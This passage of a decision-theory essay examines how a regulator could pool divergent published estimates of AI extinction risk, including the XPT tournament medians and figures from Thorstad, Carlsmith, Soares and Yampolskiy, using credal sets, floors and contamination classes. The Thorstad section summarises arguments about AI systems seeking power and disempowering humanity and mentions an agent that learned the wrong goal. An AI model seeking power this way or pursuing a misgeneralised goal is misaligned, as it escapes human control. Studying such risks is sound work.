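The XPT data suggest that this disagreement is large. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI; roughly, AI that can cheaply replace all human labour) arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%, a width of 0.80. Without that assumption the width between the same groups was 0.96, so most of the gap remained when both groups assumed AGI. The comparison is rough because the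 later question did not require AI to cause the extinction. The survey also had no matching question for a world without AGI, so the scenarios do not cover every possibility.

Levi's view suggests starting instead with every possible probability and removing those that the shared evidence rules out, so a probability can belong to the set even if nobody has published it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, apply this view to groups. People who disagree can fall back on what they all accept, and a set of probabilities can represent this common ground without favouring anyone's opinion in advance.

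The evidence that everyone accepts rules out very few probabilities of AI extinction, whereas a hundred tosses of a coin rule out most biases. The XPT participants had months to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. Levi's rule is the best justified of the six, but applied strictly to this question, it leaves the regulator with almost every probability. Only the group medians and the trimmed range give usable intervals, and one is nearly five units wider than the other.

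### What a hull ignores

Under any of these rules, the analyst usually ends up with a hull, the range from the lowest admitted estimate to the highest. The number of forecasters who give each estimate does not affect it. If one forecaster says 50% and a thousand say 1%, their average is about 1.05%, but the hull runs from 1% to 50%.

A single careless answer can set the upper or lower end of a hull, and admitting more estimates can widen a hull but never narrow it. A survey of 1,000 people will usually produce a wider hull than a survey of 30 from the same population, so a larger group's wider hull does not show that its members disagree more.

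One advantage of a hull is that repeating a figure does not change it, so copied estimates do no harm. Copying is common where original estimates are scarce. Lam and Majszak (2022) point out that papers on climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes drastically, very often refer back to one of a few surveys of experts, such as *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009). Averaging the figures in this literature would count the same experts repeatedly. Using a hull also removes much of the reason for admitting only one estimate per argument, although that rule would still exclude numbers given without an argument.

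Copying can still distort the set, because an inaccurate copy is a new estimate and may become an extreme one. It can also replace independent judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published XPT medians to anchor later forecasters, who may adjust them only slightly. A hull of those later forecasts would be narrow because the forecasters had read the same report, and the analyst could easily mistake this for growing agreement about the danger.

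A hull also gives the same result whether the analyst updates before or after combining the estimates, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana show in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*. For the XPT medians of 0.38% and 3%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a hull from 3.7% to 23.6% in either order. The ordinary average depends on the order. Averaging first and then updating gives 14.7%, while updating first and then averaging gives 13.6%. A geometric average avoids this problem but has others. With three or more mutually exclusive events, for example, only a weighted arithmetic average always bases the group's probability of an event solely on the individuals' probabilities of that event.

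### Whether the values in between belong

Levi recommends including every weighted average of a set's members, which makes the set convex. Applied to the two XPT medians, this rule also admits 1% and 2%, which neither group gave as its median. Philosophers dispute whether the set should be convex.

The main argument against convexity is that averaging the experts' probabilities can make hazards dependent even when every expert considers them independent, so a convex set can contain opinions that every expert rejects. Stewart and Ojea Quintana list preserving agreement about independence among the standard requirements for a method of combining opinions. An analyst who kept only the experts' own opinions would meet this requirement.

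For one event and two actions the dispute makes no difference, but a third action can change this. Suppose that the regulator can also order a staged release, which costs 0.5 if the system is safe and 20 if it is dangerous. As before, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99. The expected losses are:

| Probability of danger | Let it run | Staged release | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
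| 1% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3% | 2.97 | 1.09 | 0.97 |

Staged release is the best option for probabilities between about 0.63% and 2.4%, but not at either median. A regulator might permit an action only if it is best at some probability in the set. That regulator must reject staged release if the set contains only the two medians, but may permit it if the set is the full interval.

For the XPT question, the values between 0.38% and 3% are worth including because people hold them. The median of all the non-zero answers was about 1%. The gap appears only because the analyst has reduced two overlapping groups to one number each. The objection about independence is still serious for an analyst who wants a joint set for AI and, say, engineered pandemics.

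### Who gives a number and who declines

An admission rule can only select from published estimates, and people who publish estimates differ from people who do not. Many safety researchers chose the field because they were already worried. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that members of the AI safety community also use a high p(doom) to signal commitment. They see a weaker form of the same bias among professional forecasters, whose community overlaps with groups concerned about existential risk.

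Sceptics often decline to give a number, but an analyst can make some use of their remarks. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, has said only that extinction is "pretty unlikely". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has refused to name a number but considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid, which would put it below roughly 1 in a million this century. If his opinion belongs in the set, the lower probability must be below that figure.

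Oversampling worried respondents raises an average, but it doesn't change a hull that already includes the most worried of them. Missing respondents do distort a hull if their estimates would have fallen outside it. Of the 29 AI experts in the XPT, 27 gave answers between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and the other two gave answers orders of magnitude lower. If those two had declined to take part, the lower end of the AI experts' hull would have risen to about 1 in 1,000. Losing two of the worried experts would have changed the upper end far less, because others gave similar answers. The lower end of a set of AI estimates therefore deserves less trust than the upper end, especially when the analyst has only public statements.

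### The case for admitting no estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor would exclude every estimate of existential risk from AI, at least from government policymaking. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, where the choice of comparison group might change the answer by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

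A tested theory can take the place of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between their size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable model exists for either.

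The only basis left for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, and even a good record is almost no reason to trust that judgement about very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, whose events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1%.

G's floor is ε = 0.01, and its error affects only a fraction ε of the forecasts. In those cases F's expected advantage is of order ε on the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Over all forecasts the advantage is therefore of order ε². Chance variation in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N), so detecting F's advantage takes on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes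 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. A forecaster could overstate tiny risks by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent record. Understating them can be penalized much more heavily, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to give a higher probability.

Using the XPT does not avoid this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

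Narayanan and Kapoor add the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number nobody can explain is not one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He describes planners at a computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes or laptops would supply it.

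The regulator still has to act even if every estimate is excluded. If nothing replaces the estimates, the set runs from 0 to 1. This vacuous set permits both restriction and release whenever each would be a mistake in some circumstances. Evidence cannot narrow it, because multiplying every possible odds figure by the same likelihood ratio gives back the same set.

The regulator could instead let the system run by default. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and for that reason they do not examine why forecasters might underestimate the danger. But the regulator's threshold is 1%, so letting the system run is the better choice only if the danger is less probable than that. A regulator who always lets it run acts as if certain that the probability is below 1%, and nobody has stated or defended that prior.

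The essay itself contains hints of such a prior. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%. Their remark assumes that 15% is clearly high, though they don't offer 0.015% as an estimate of the risk. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that unreliable forecasts cannot support this prediction either.

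Their positive advice fits robust Bayesian analysis well. They want policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If such a policy also helps when the danger is real, it is better than inaction at probabilities of 0 and 1, and therefore at every probability in between, so nobody needs an estimate to choose it. But this settles only the choices where precaution has no net downside, and governments also face choices where the downside is large.

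The objection is stronger against narrow sets than wide ones. A regulator who adopts the interval from 0.38% to 3% relies on two medians to rule out every value outside it, and Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt that the medians can do this. With a much wider interval, the regulator claims only to have found no grounds for excluding the values inside it, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves.

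### A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists had a similar problem when they wanted probabilities for drastic changes in the climate system but had few data and no adequate models for some of them. Between October 2005 and April 2006, Kriegler and colleagues asked each of 52 experts for a probability interval instead of a single probability.

The main results concern five events: the collapse of a major Atlantic current system, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions. The questionnaire defined each event by its final state, such as Greenland becoming largely ice-free. The experts judged whether warming would trigger each event, meaning start it or make it inevitable, under three temperature ranges up to the year 2200. Kriegler and colleagues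 produced a separate set of probabilities for each range.

For each event, the experts said whether triggering it was more probable than not. They then marked the verbal descriptions of likelihood that did not fit their beliefs, and finally gave cautious lower and upper bounds on the probability. A program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them later. The procedure resembles Levi's rule, since the experts had to say which probabilities they could exclude.

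Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities, which left 43. A third of the intervals covered at least half the range from 0 to 1. Participation was voluntary, so worried scientists may have been more likely to take part, and asking about a disaster can make it seem possible. The intervals offered some protection against these biases, because an expert could express concern through a high upper bound and doubt through a lower bound of zero. The experts gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high.

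Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower bounds and the upper bounds of these intervals separately instead of taking their hull, and used only the experts who knew most about each event. They had no good basis for weighting the experts, so they also let each expert's weight vary by up to 50% or up to 100% around an equal share, and chose the weights that made the combined interval as wide as possible. With 100% variation, an expert's weight can range from zero to double the equal share, so the lowest possible average gives double weight to the lower half of the answers and ignores the rest.

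Varying the weights around equality is a compromise between averaging the estimates and taking their hull. For the two XPT medians, equal weights give 1.69%, varying each weight by up to 50% gives an interval from 1.0% to 2.3%, and varying each by up to 100% gives the whole hull, from 0.38% to 3%. With more experts, even 100% variation gives an interval narrower than the hull, so a single outlier has limited influence. But the interval then depends on how many experts hold each view, as an average does.

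From the combined intervals, Kriegler and colleagues calculated a lower bound for the probability of triggering at least one of the five events:

| Warming above the level of 2000 | Equal weights | Weights varying by 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper bounds were close to 1 in every case except low warming with equal weights, where the bound was 0.86. The results were still useful because the lower bounds for medium and high warming were well above the probabilities of catastrophe that economists were using. One well-known assessment, for example, gave 1.2% for 2.5 °C of warming and 6.8% for 6 °C, although the economists had defined catastrophe by lost output.

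A set with a lower bound of 56% supports precaution at any threshold below that, regardless of its upper bound. The wide XPT set has a lower bound of about 1 in a million, so it supports precaution only when the threshold is below that.

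## Estimates near zero and near certainty

The lower end of the wide XPT set depends on a few very small answers and on an analyst's decision to exclude seven answers of zero. Several well-known people have published estimates outside that set, some far below it and some far above. If the regulator includes all of these estimates, almost no evidence will be strong enough to move the resulting set across the threshold for precaution.

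### The lowest estimates

Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that LeCun, at a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, considered the risk from AI as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. It adds that the physicist Max Tegmark, who argued against LeCun, put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million. Other estimates put it nearer 1 in a million per century. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* (2024) gives LeCun's figure as below 0.01%, a limit 100 times higher again, and cites no statement by him. The limits drawn from this one remark therefore differ by a factor of 10,000.

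Scribner reports that by September 2026 LeCun was calling any figure a wild guess and AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison allows a much higher probability than the asteroid comparison does. The XPT superforecasters' median probability of extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.074%, and a nuclear holocaust that leaves survivors must be more likely than that.

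LeCun gave his reasons in an interview with The Hub, recorded before the debate. He regards AI safety as an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable. He argued that people will have to build advanced AI step by step, rather than it simply emerging, and that they will stop if they cannot make it safe, as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. He also expects such machines not to want power, because he thinks humans' drive for dominance comes from their evolution as a hierarchical social species. He accepts that criminals may obtain powerful AI, but expects the far more numerous people who oppose them to have better AI.

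LeCun's reasons depend on forecasts that could be wrong. In the same interview, he called language models like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years, by mid-2028. If models like ChatGPT instead reach human-level intelligence, his reasoning would support a higher estimate.

The philosopher David Thorstad's estimate is easier to examine. In 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess Carlsmith's model of an AI catastrophe by 2070. The model has two further steps after the four described earlier: that power-seeking by AI systems grows until it disempowers all of humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Here are Thorstad's probabilities beside those of Carlsmith and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI:

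| Step, given the steps before it | Thorstad | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that can plan and act is possible and affordable | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 0.1% | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power in high-impact ways | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| This disempowers all of humanity | 0.5% | 40% | 95% |
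| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.000022% | 5.1% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 0.00002% | 5% | 65% |

Thorstad's overall estimate is 1 in 5 million. Nearly all of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two steps: whether safe systems are much harder to build, and whether power-seeking would end up disempowering everyone. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40% for both steps, his overall estimate would be 0.7%.

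In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets out his current objections to the argument. Its defenders observe that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may still decline to pursue power, and that an agent that seeks some power may not want enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, as when one trained to open chests learned to collect keys instead. But he thinks such examples come from simple systems and fall far short of the failure the argument requires.

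As further evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and the model refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do. A reader of von Wendt's post raised the relevant objection that an AI might understand what people want and still not care.

Thorstad's paper concludes that the leading arguments do not establish that AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Someone could accept this and still put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 500. To justify an estimate of 1 in 5 million, they would also need positive reasons to be confident that AI is safe, such as those behind Thorstad's 0.1%.

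The XPT zeros are anonymous. Among public figures, the investor Marc Andreessen has given 0%, and the software engineer Grady Booch has given about zero. Booch compared the danger to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him, presumably meaning only that the danger is not worth considering. A small room holds about 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, so the chance that all of them gather in one eighth of it is a decimal point followed by roughly 10²⁶ zeros. If the comparison were taken literally and used as the lower bound, the set would have a width of about 10²⁶.

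### The highest estimates

Nate Soares, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a probability above 77% for the same catastrophe by the same date. Soares expected powerful AI sooner than Carlsmith did, and thought humanity would respond too incompetently to benefit from warnings. The odds implied by Soares's minimum are 17 million times Thorstad's, a width of 7.2. Soares and Thorstad answered the same question, so this comparison avoids the differences in dates and definitions that complicate most comparisons of extreme estimates.

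Soares also objected to the model's structure. Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but Soares thinks the question should be how many must go right for humanity to survive. If there are six conditions, each 80% likely given the others, the probability of a catastrophe is 26% when it requires all six and 74% when survival does. Kokotajlo shared the worry that splitting an event into many stages makes it look too unlikely, which may explain why his overall estimate is higher than the product of his steps.

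Lists of such estimates put the figure for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, at more than 95%. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI the goals its makers intend, and that a first failure would leave no one alive to try again. The book's title makes a conditional claim, so the overall probability also depends on whether anyone builds such a system. The figure is undated, and it cannot set an upper bound because it is only a minimum.

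The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is the closest to certainty of any named here. Windows Central reports it as 99.9% over the next hundred years, Scribner as 99.99%, and TechRadar as 99.999999%. The corresponding odds range from 999 to 1 to about 100 million to 1, a difference of a factor of about 100,000, although the percentages look almost identical.

Part of Yampolskiy's case, as reported by Business Insider, is that people cannot predict what a smarter system will do, any more than squirrels can predict what people will do. He also compares reliable control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine because it would have to work for ever without a single disastrous failure. Windows Central instead presents the machine as a possible remedy.

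This argument can work without a high risk in any one year. A constant yearly risk of 6.7% gives a 99.9% chance of a catastrophe within a century, and a yearly risk of about 17% gives 99.999999%. But the calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If there is even a 1% chance that people find a lasting method of control, or never build such a system, the total cannot exceed 99%.

### What exactly 0 and 1 do to a set

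Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio λ. An estimate of 0 has odds of zero, which stay zero for any finite λ, and an estimate of 1 has infinite odds, which stay infinite for any positive λ. If an observation would be impossible without the danger, Bayes' rule is undefined for a prior of 0 because it requires dividing by zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, except for logical falsehoods and truths. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended leaving a tiny probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because someone who gave it a probability of 0 would not change their mind even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

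In a credal set, a single estimate of 0 permanently fixes the lower probability at 0. Suppose the regulator's set runs from 0 to 37%. Reassuring evidence with a λ of 1/1,000 lowers the upper end to 0.06%, so the regulator learns that the system is almost certainly safe. Alarming evidence with a λ of 1,000 raises the upper end to 99.8% but leaves the lower end at 0. Evidence can therefore make this set support release, but it can never make it support restriction at any threshold. A single estimate of exactly 1 has the opposite effect.

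If the set contains both 0 and 1, its convex hull is the whole interval from 0 to 1, called the vacuous set, which no evidence can narrow. Including Andreessen's 0% and rounding Yampolskiy's figure to 100% would produce this result.

### Sets that only approach 0 and 1

Removing the exact values does not solve the problem. Consider a set that contains estimates as close to 0 and as close to 1 as one likes, but neither 0 nor 1. Every member can learn from evidence, yet the bounds still do not move. The proof takes two lines:

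- For any odds x > 0, however small, some member had old odds below x/λ, so its new odds are below x.
- For any odds y, however large, some member had old odds above y/λ, so its new odds are above y.

Suppose that λ is a million. A member of the set that started with odds of danger of 1 to a billion is now at 1 to 1,000, which is a large change. But another member started at 1 to 10¹⁵ and is now at 1 to a billion, where the first one started. For every member that moves, the set contains a lower one that moves into its place.

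Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley pointed out the problem in 1991, and the philosophers James Joyce, Susanna Rinard and Aron Vallinder have since disagreed about how serious it is. Joyce accepts the result in cases of extreme ignorance because he thinks nobody can learn without some prior view of how data should change their beliefs. Rinard rejects the full range as a starting point because she thinks a rational person ought to be able to learn in such cases.

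Rinard's position is more convincing for the regulator's safety test. The same λ applies to every prior in the regulator's set, so the meaning of the result is not in dispute and only the starting probabilities differ. A set that cannot change in response to such a result is of no use to the person who ordered the test.

Walley preferred sets of priors that are almost vacuous but limit how much any prior can outweigh the data. In one such model, after n tosses of a coin with k heads, the probability of heads on the next toss runs from k/(n+2) to (k+2)/(n+2). This interval is 0 to 1 before any toss and about 0.49 to 0.51 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. It can narrow because no prior has more influence than two tosses would have.

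Calculating an interval from past outcomes works for events that repeat, but human extinction does not. Treating each year as a separate trial would not help much. With no extinctions in 100 years, the interval for the next year would run from 0 to 2%, and the lower end would stay at 0 because anyone alive to do the calculation would have no extinctions to count.

Another reply changes the updating rule. After each result, the regulator discards the members under which that result was too improbable, and updates the rest. In the regulator's safety test, the probability of a failure was about 50% under a member near 1 and about 5% under a member near 0. If the regulator keeps only members under which a failure was at least a fifth as probable as under the highest member, it discards every member below 11%. After it updates the rest on a failure, the lower probability is 56%.

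One failed test has thus turned complete ignorance into a better-than-even chance of disaster, which is hard to accept. If the regulator lowered the cut-off to a twentieth of the highest probability, the set would lose no members and remain vacuous. The outcome depends entirely on the cut-off, and the evidence provides no basis for choosing one.

Vallinder argues that belief inertia is much more general than these examples suggest, and that it is hard to avoid without giving up the original reason for using sets, which was to include every opinion compatible with the evidence. This seems right for AI danger, because the shared evidence does not exclude a prior of 1 in 10¹⁵. An analyst who excludes that prior needs a reason other than the shared evidence.

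### The case for keeping extreme estimates

An extreme estimate may be correct, and its distance from 50% is not a sign of a mistake. An asteroid risk of 1 in 100 million is not suspicious merely because it is small. Likewise, Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from a moderate yearly risk if that risk persists.

Trimming assumes that the truth is not at the edges of the distribution. Cutoffs at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the XPT answers exclude estimates by rank, regardless of the reasoning behind them. They exclude Thorstad's figure, which comes with six probabilities that anyone can dispute, but would keep an answer of 10% that a participant gave without much thought. More than a tenth of the XPT superforecasters gave figures lower than Thorstad's, though for a different event and date.

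Outsiders have also been right before. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within days Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. AI researchers have misjudged their own field too. Tegmark told The Hub in 2023 that most of them had recently thought machines were decades from mastering language. According to LeCun, Hinton had thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away before revising this to about 20.

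These cases show that a consensus can be badly wrong, but people remember the outsiders who turned out to be right and forget most of the others. Thorstad and Yampolskiy cannot both be right about AI. The history is a reason to give some weight to estimates far from the middle of the distribution, but not to trust any particular one.

### The case for leaving them out

Many extreme figures are rounded versions of vaguer opinions. A forecaster who answers 0% may consider extinction impossible, or may think the probability is too small to write out. Yampolskiy's three published figures probably do not reflect three different opinions. The extra nines express emphasis in conversation, but each one adds 1 to the width of a credal set.

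Journalists and bloggers can also attach a number to the wrong event. Von Wendt first reported that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, had put existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to explain that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands he had requested from researchers at a workshop. Such errors matter most for the lowest and highest estimates in a set, because a single figure can determine a bound.

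No one can test the precision of extreme estimates either, since even an excellent record is almost no evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters showed. Modest doubt about one's own reasoning also outweighs such estimates. If a sceptic gives a 1% chance that the argument for 1 in 5 million is mistaken, and would accept Carlsmith's 5% in that case, the overall probability is at least 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, which is 2,500 times the original figure. Thorstad may reply that his 0.1% and 0.5% already allow for error, but he would then be claiming an accuracy that few people have shown on such questions.

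The response format can produce an extreme answer on its own. In the public test that accompanied the XPT, asking for odds with examples of rare events, instead of percentages, lowered the median estimate for extinction from any cause from 5% to about 1 in 30 million. The odds fell by a factor of about 1.6 million, a width of 6.2, which is larger than the 5.8 width of the entire wide set.

The experiment introduced the odds and the examples together, so it cannot show which mattered more, or which answer was better. Percentages may discourage people from going below 1%, while a list of rare events may pull their answers towards the probabilities of those events. The result does show that people who give a tiny probability do not necessarily hold that view firmly.

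Other formats encourage zeros directly. In a 2022 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to divide 100% among several outcomes, one of which was extremely bad, such as human extinction. To give that outcome a one-in-a-million chance, a researcher had to enter 0.0001% and divide the other 99.9999% among the rest, so entering 0 was much easier. In a 2023 opinion poll by Rethink Priorities, 66% of respondents chose "not at all likely", the lowest option available, for extinction by AI within ten years. An analyst who recorded that answer as 0% would be attributing to respondents a certainty that the poll gave them no way to confirm or deny.

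### Floors, ceilings and stated zeros

The simplest remedy is to set a floor and a ceiling, and to move any estimate outside them to the nearest limit. The table below shows how different floors affect the wide XPT set when its upper probability is fixed at 37%. The last column shows how strong the evidence must be before every probability in the set favours restriction at the regulator's threshold of 1%.

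| Lower probability | Width | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | no finite value is enough |
| 1 in 100 billion (lowest nonzero answer) | 10.8 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 5 million (Thorstad's figure) | 6.5 | 50,500 |
| About 1 in a million (5th percentile) | 5.8 | 10,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.8 | 101 |
| 0.05% | 3.1 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 1 |

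Each tenfold increase in the floor reduces the width by 1 and the required evidence by a factor of ten. A set bounded by the lowest nonzero answer has almost the same defect as a vacuous one. Evidence can change it in principle, but it would take nine independent failures of the regulator's safety test to reach a likelihood ratio of a billion, and slightly more evidence than that to cross the threshold.

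A ceiling makes no difference to this set unless it is below 37%, but it would matter if the regulator included Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999%. With that as the upper probability, the regulator would need evidence of safety with a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 10 billion before every prior in the set supported release. A ceiling of 99.9% would relax this requirement to about 1 in 100,000.

The evidence alone does not establish a floor. A floor of 1% would put the whole set at or above the regulator's threshold, which would decide the outcome before any testing. The 0.05% figure is at least supported by an argument, since it comes from a stated chance of error and a stated probability if the error is real. Critics can dispute each number separately and ask how often careful arguments about new technologies have turned out to be wrong.

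Stated zeros need different treatment because they are incomplete answers. If a form accepts percentages to two decimal places, a zero means anything below 0.005%, so the analyst knows only an upper limit for that forecaster's opinion. Including the full range from 0 to 0.005% would return the lower bound to zero, which rules nothing out. Including only 0.005% gives a usable number, but it assigns the forecaster the highest probability the answer allows. This convention is reasonable if the analyst states it openly, and it is better than deleting the answer, which removes a sceptic from the pool.

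Percentile trimming uses only the order of the answers, so it does not require deciding what a zero means. The independent analyst who calculated the wide set still removed the zeros before trimming. Counting them would have moved the 5th percentile from roughly the eighth-smallest nonzero answer to about the second-smallest, so the wide set is narrower than a trimmed range of all 163 answers. Trimming works only when zeros are rare. They made up 4.3% of the XPT answers, and two or three more would have brought the 5th percentile to zero.

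The remaining remedy, asking forecasters for their reasons, is the only one that can distinguish Thorstad's estimate from a number typed in haste. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had to give a probability for each step. The organisation later funded similar reviews by 21 superforecasters, who were also asked whether splitting the problem into stages had misled them. An analyst could also ask every forecaster with an extreme estimate what evidence would change it. If the answer is "nothing", the forecaster really means 0 or 1, and Cromwell's rule is a good ground for excluding the estimate. A forecaster who said 0% but can name an observation that would cause alarm does not really hold a probability of zero, and can give a better number.

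Asking for reasons takes far more work than trimming and does not guarantee a narrow set. Thorstad and Soares both gave reasons, and a set that includes both their estimates is at least 7.2 wide, compared with 5.8 for the trimmed XPT answers. It does remove the values that no evidence could change, but a regulator who wants a narrower set has to judge which reasons are good.

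## Drawing the set around a central estimate: contamination and density-ratio classes

A regulator who cannot decide which extreme estimates to admit can instead choose one probability as the best single estimate, treat it as the base prior, and admit every prior close enough to it, whether or not anyone has published it. The regulator must then decide what "close" means and how close a prior must be. Statisticians have mostly used two definitions of closeness, which give very different sets for an event with a probability of a few per cent.

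### Mixtures and ratios

Sivaganesan traces the epsilon-contamination class in Bayesian statistics to Peter Huber, who studied it in 1973. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write each member of the class as

π = (1−ε)π₀ + εq.

Here π₀ is the base prior, q is the "contamination", which can be any other prior, and ε is how much error the analyst thinks the base prior could contain. With ε = 0.1, the base prior gets 90% of the weight and q gets the other 10%.

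For a yes-or-no event, q is a single probability between 0 and 1. A contamination that rules the event out (q = 0) gives the lower end of the set, and one that is certain of it (q = 1) gives the upper end:

lower probability = (1−ε)p₀, upper probability = (1−ε)p₀ + ε.

The AI experts' median in the XPT was 3%. With that as the base prior and ε = 0.1, the contamination set runs from 2.7% to 12.7%.

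The contamination class is a mixture of the base prior and the vacuous set. Evidence can't change the vacuous set, but it can change the mixture, because both ends of the mixture lie strictly between 0 and 1 as long as ε is below 1 and the base prior is neither 0 nor 1.

DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, introduced the density-ratio class. A prior belongs to it if, for any two possibilities a and b,

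π(a)/π(b) ≤ k × π₀(a)/π₀(b).

A density-ratio class contains every prior whose ratio of weights between any two possibilities is at most k times the base prior's ratio. For a yes-or-no event, that ratio is the odds, so if the base odds are o₀, the set runs from o₀/k to k·o₀. With a base prior of 3% and a k of 2, the set runs from 1.5% to 5.8%. Its width in log₁₀ odds is 2 log₁₀ k, whatever the base prior.

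### Why contamination is lopsided for rare events

Suppose the regulator wants a set around 3% that reaches down to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A contamination class must then satisfy (1−ε) × 3% = 0.38%, which requires an ε of about 0.87 and puts the upper end at 88%. A density-ratio class with the same lower end needs a k of about 8.1, and its upper end is 20%.

| Set around 3% | Lower | Upper | Width |
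|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | 2.7% | 12.7% | 0.72 |
| Density-ratio, k = 2.29 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 0.72 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.87 | 0.38% | 88% | 3.27 |
| Density-ratio, k = 8.1 | 0.38% | 20% | 1.82 |

Contamination can lower a base probability p₀ by at most εp₀ and raise it by at most ε(1−p₀). The maximum increase is therefore (1−p₀)/p₀ times the maximum decrease. The two are equal when p₀ is 50%, but the increase is about 32 times as large at 3% and about a million times as large at one in a million. When p₀ is close to 1, the maximum decrease is the larger of the two.

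The same ε therefore means very different things for different base priors:

| Base prior | Contamination, ε = 0.1 | Width | Density-ratio, k = 2.29 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% to 55% | 0.17 | 30% to 70% | 0.72 |
| 3% | 2.7% to 12.7% | 0.72 | 1.3% to 6.6% | 0.72 |
| 0.38% | 0.34% to 10.3% | 1.53 | 0.17% to 0.87% | 0.72 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9 in a million to 10% | 5.09 | 0.44 to 2.3 in a million | 0.72 |

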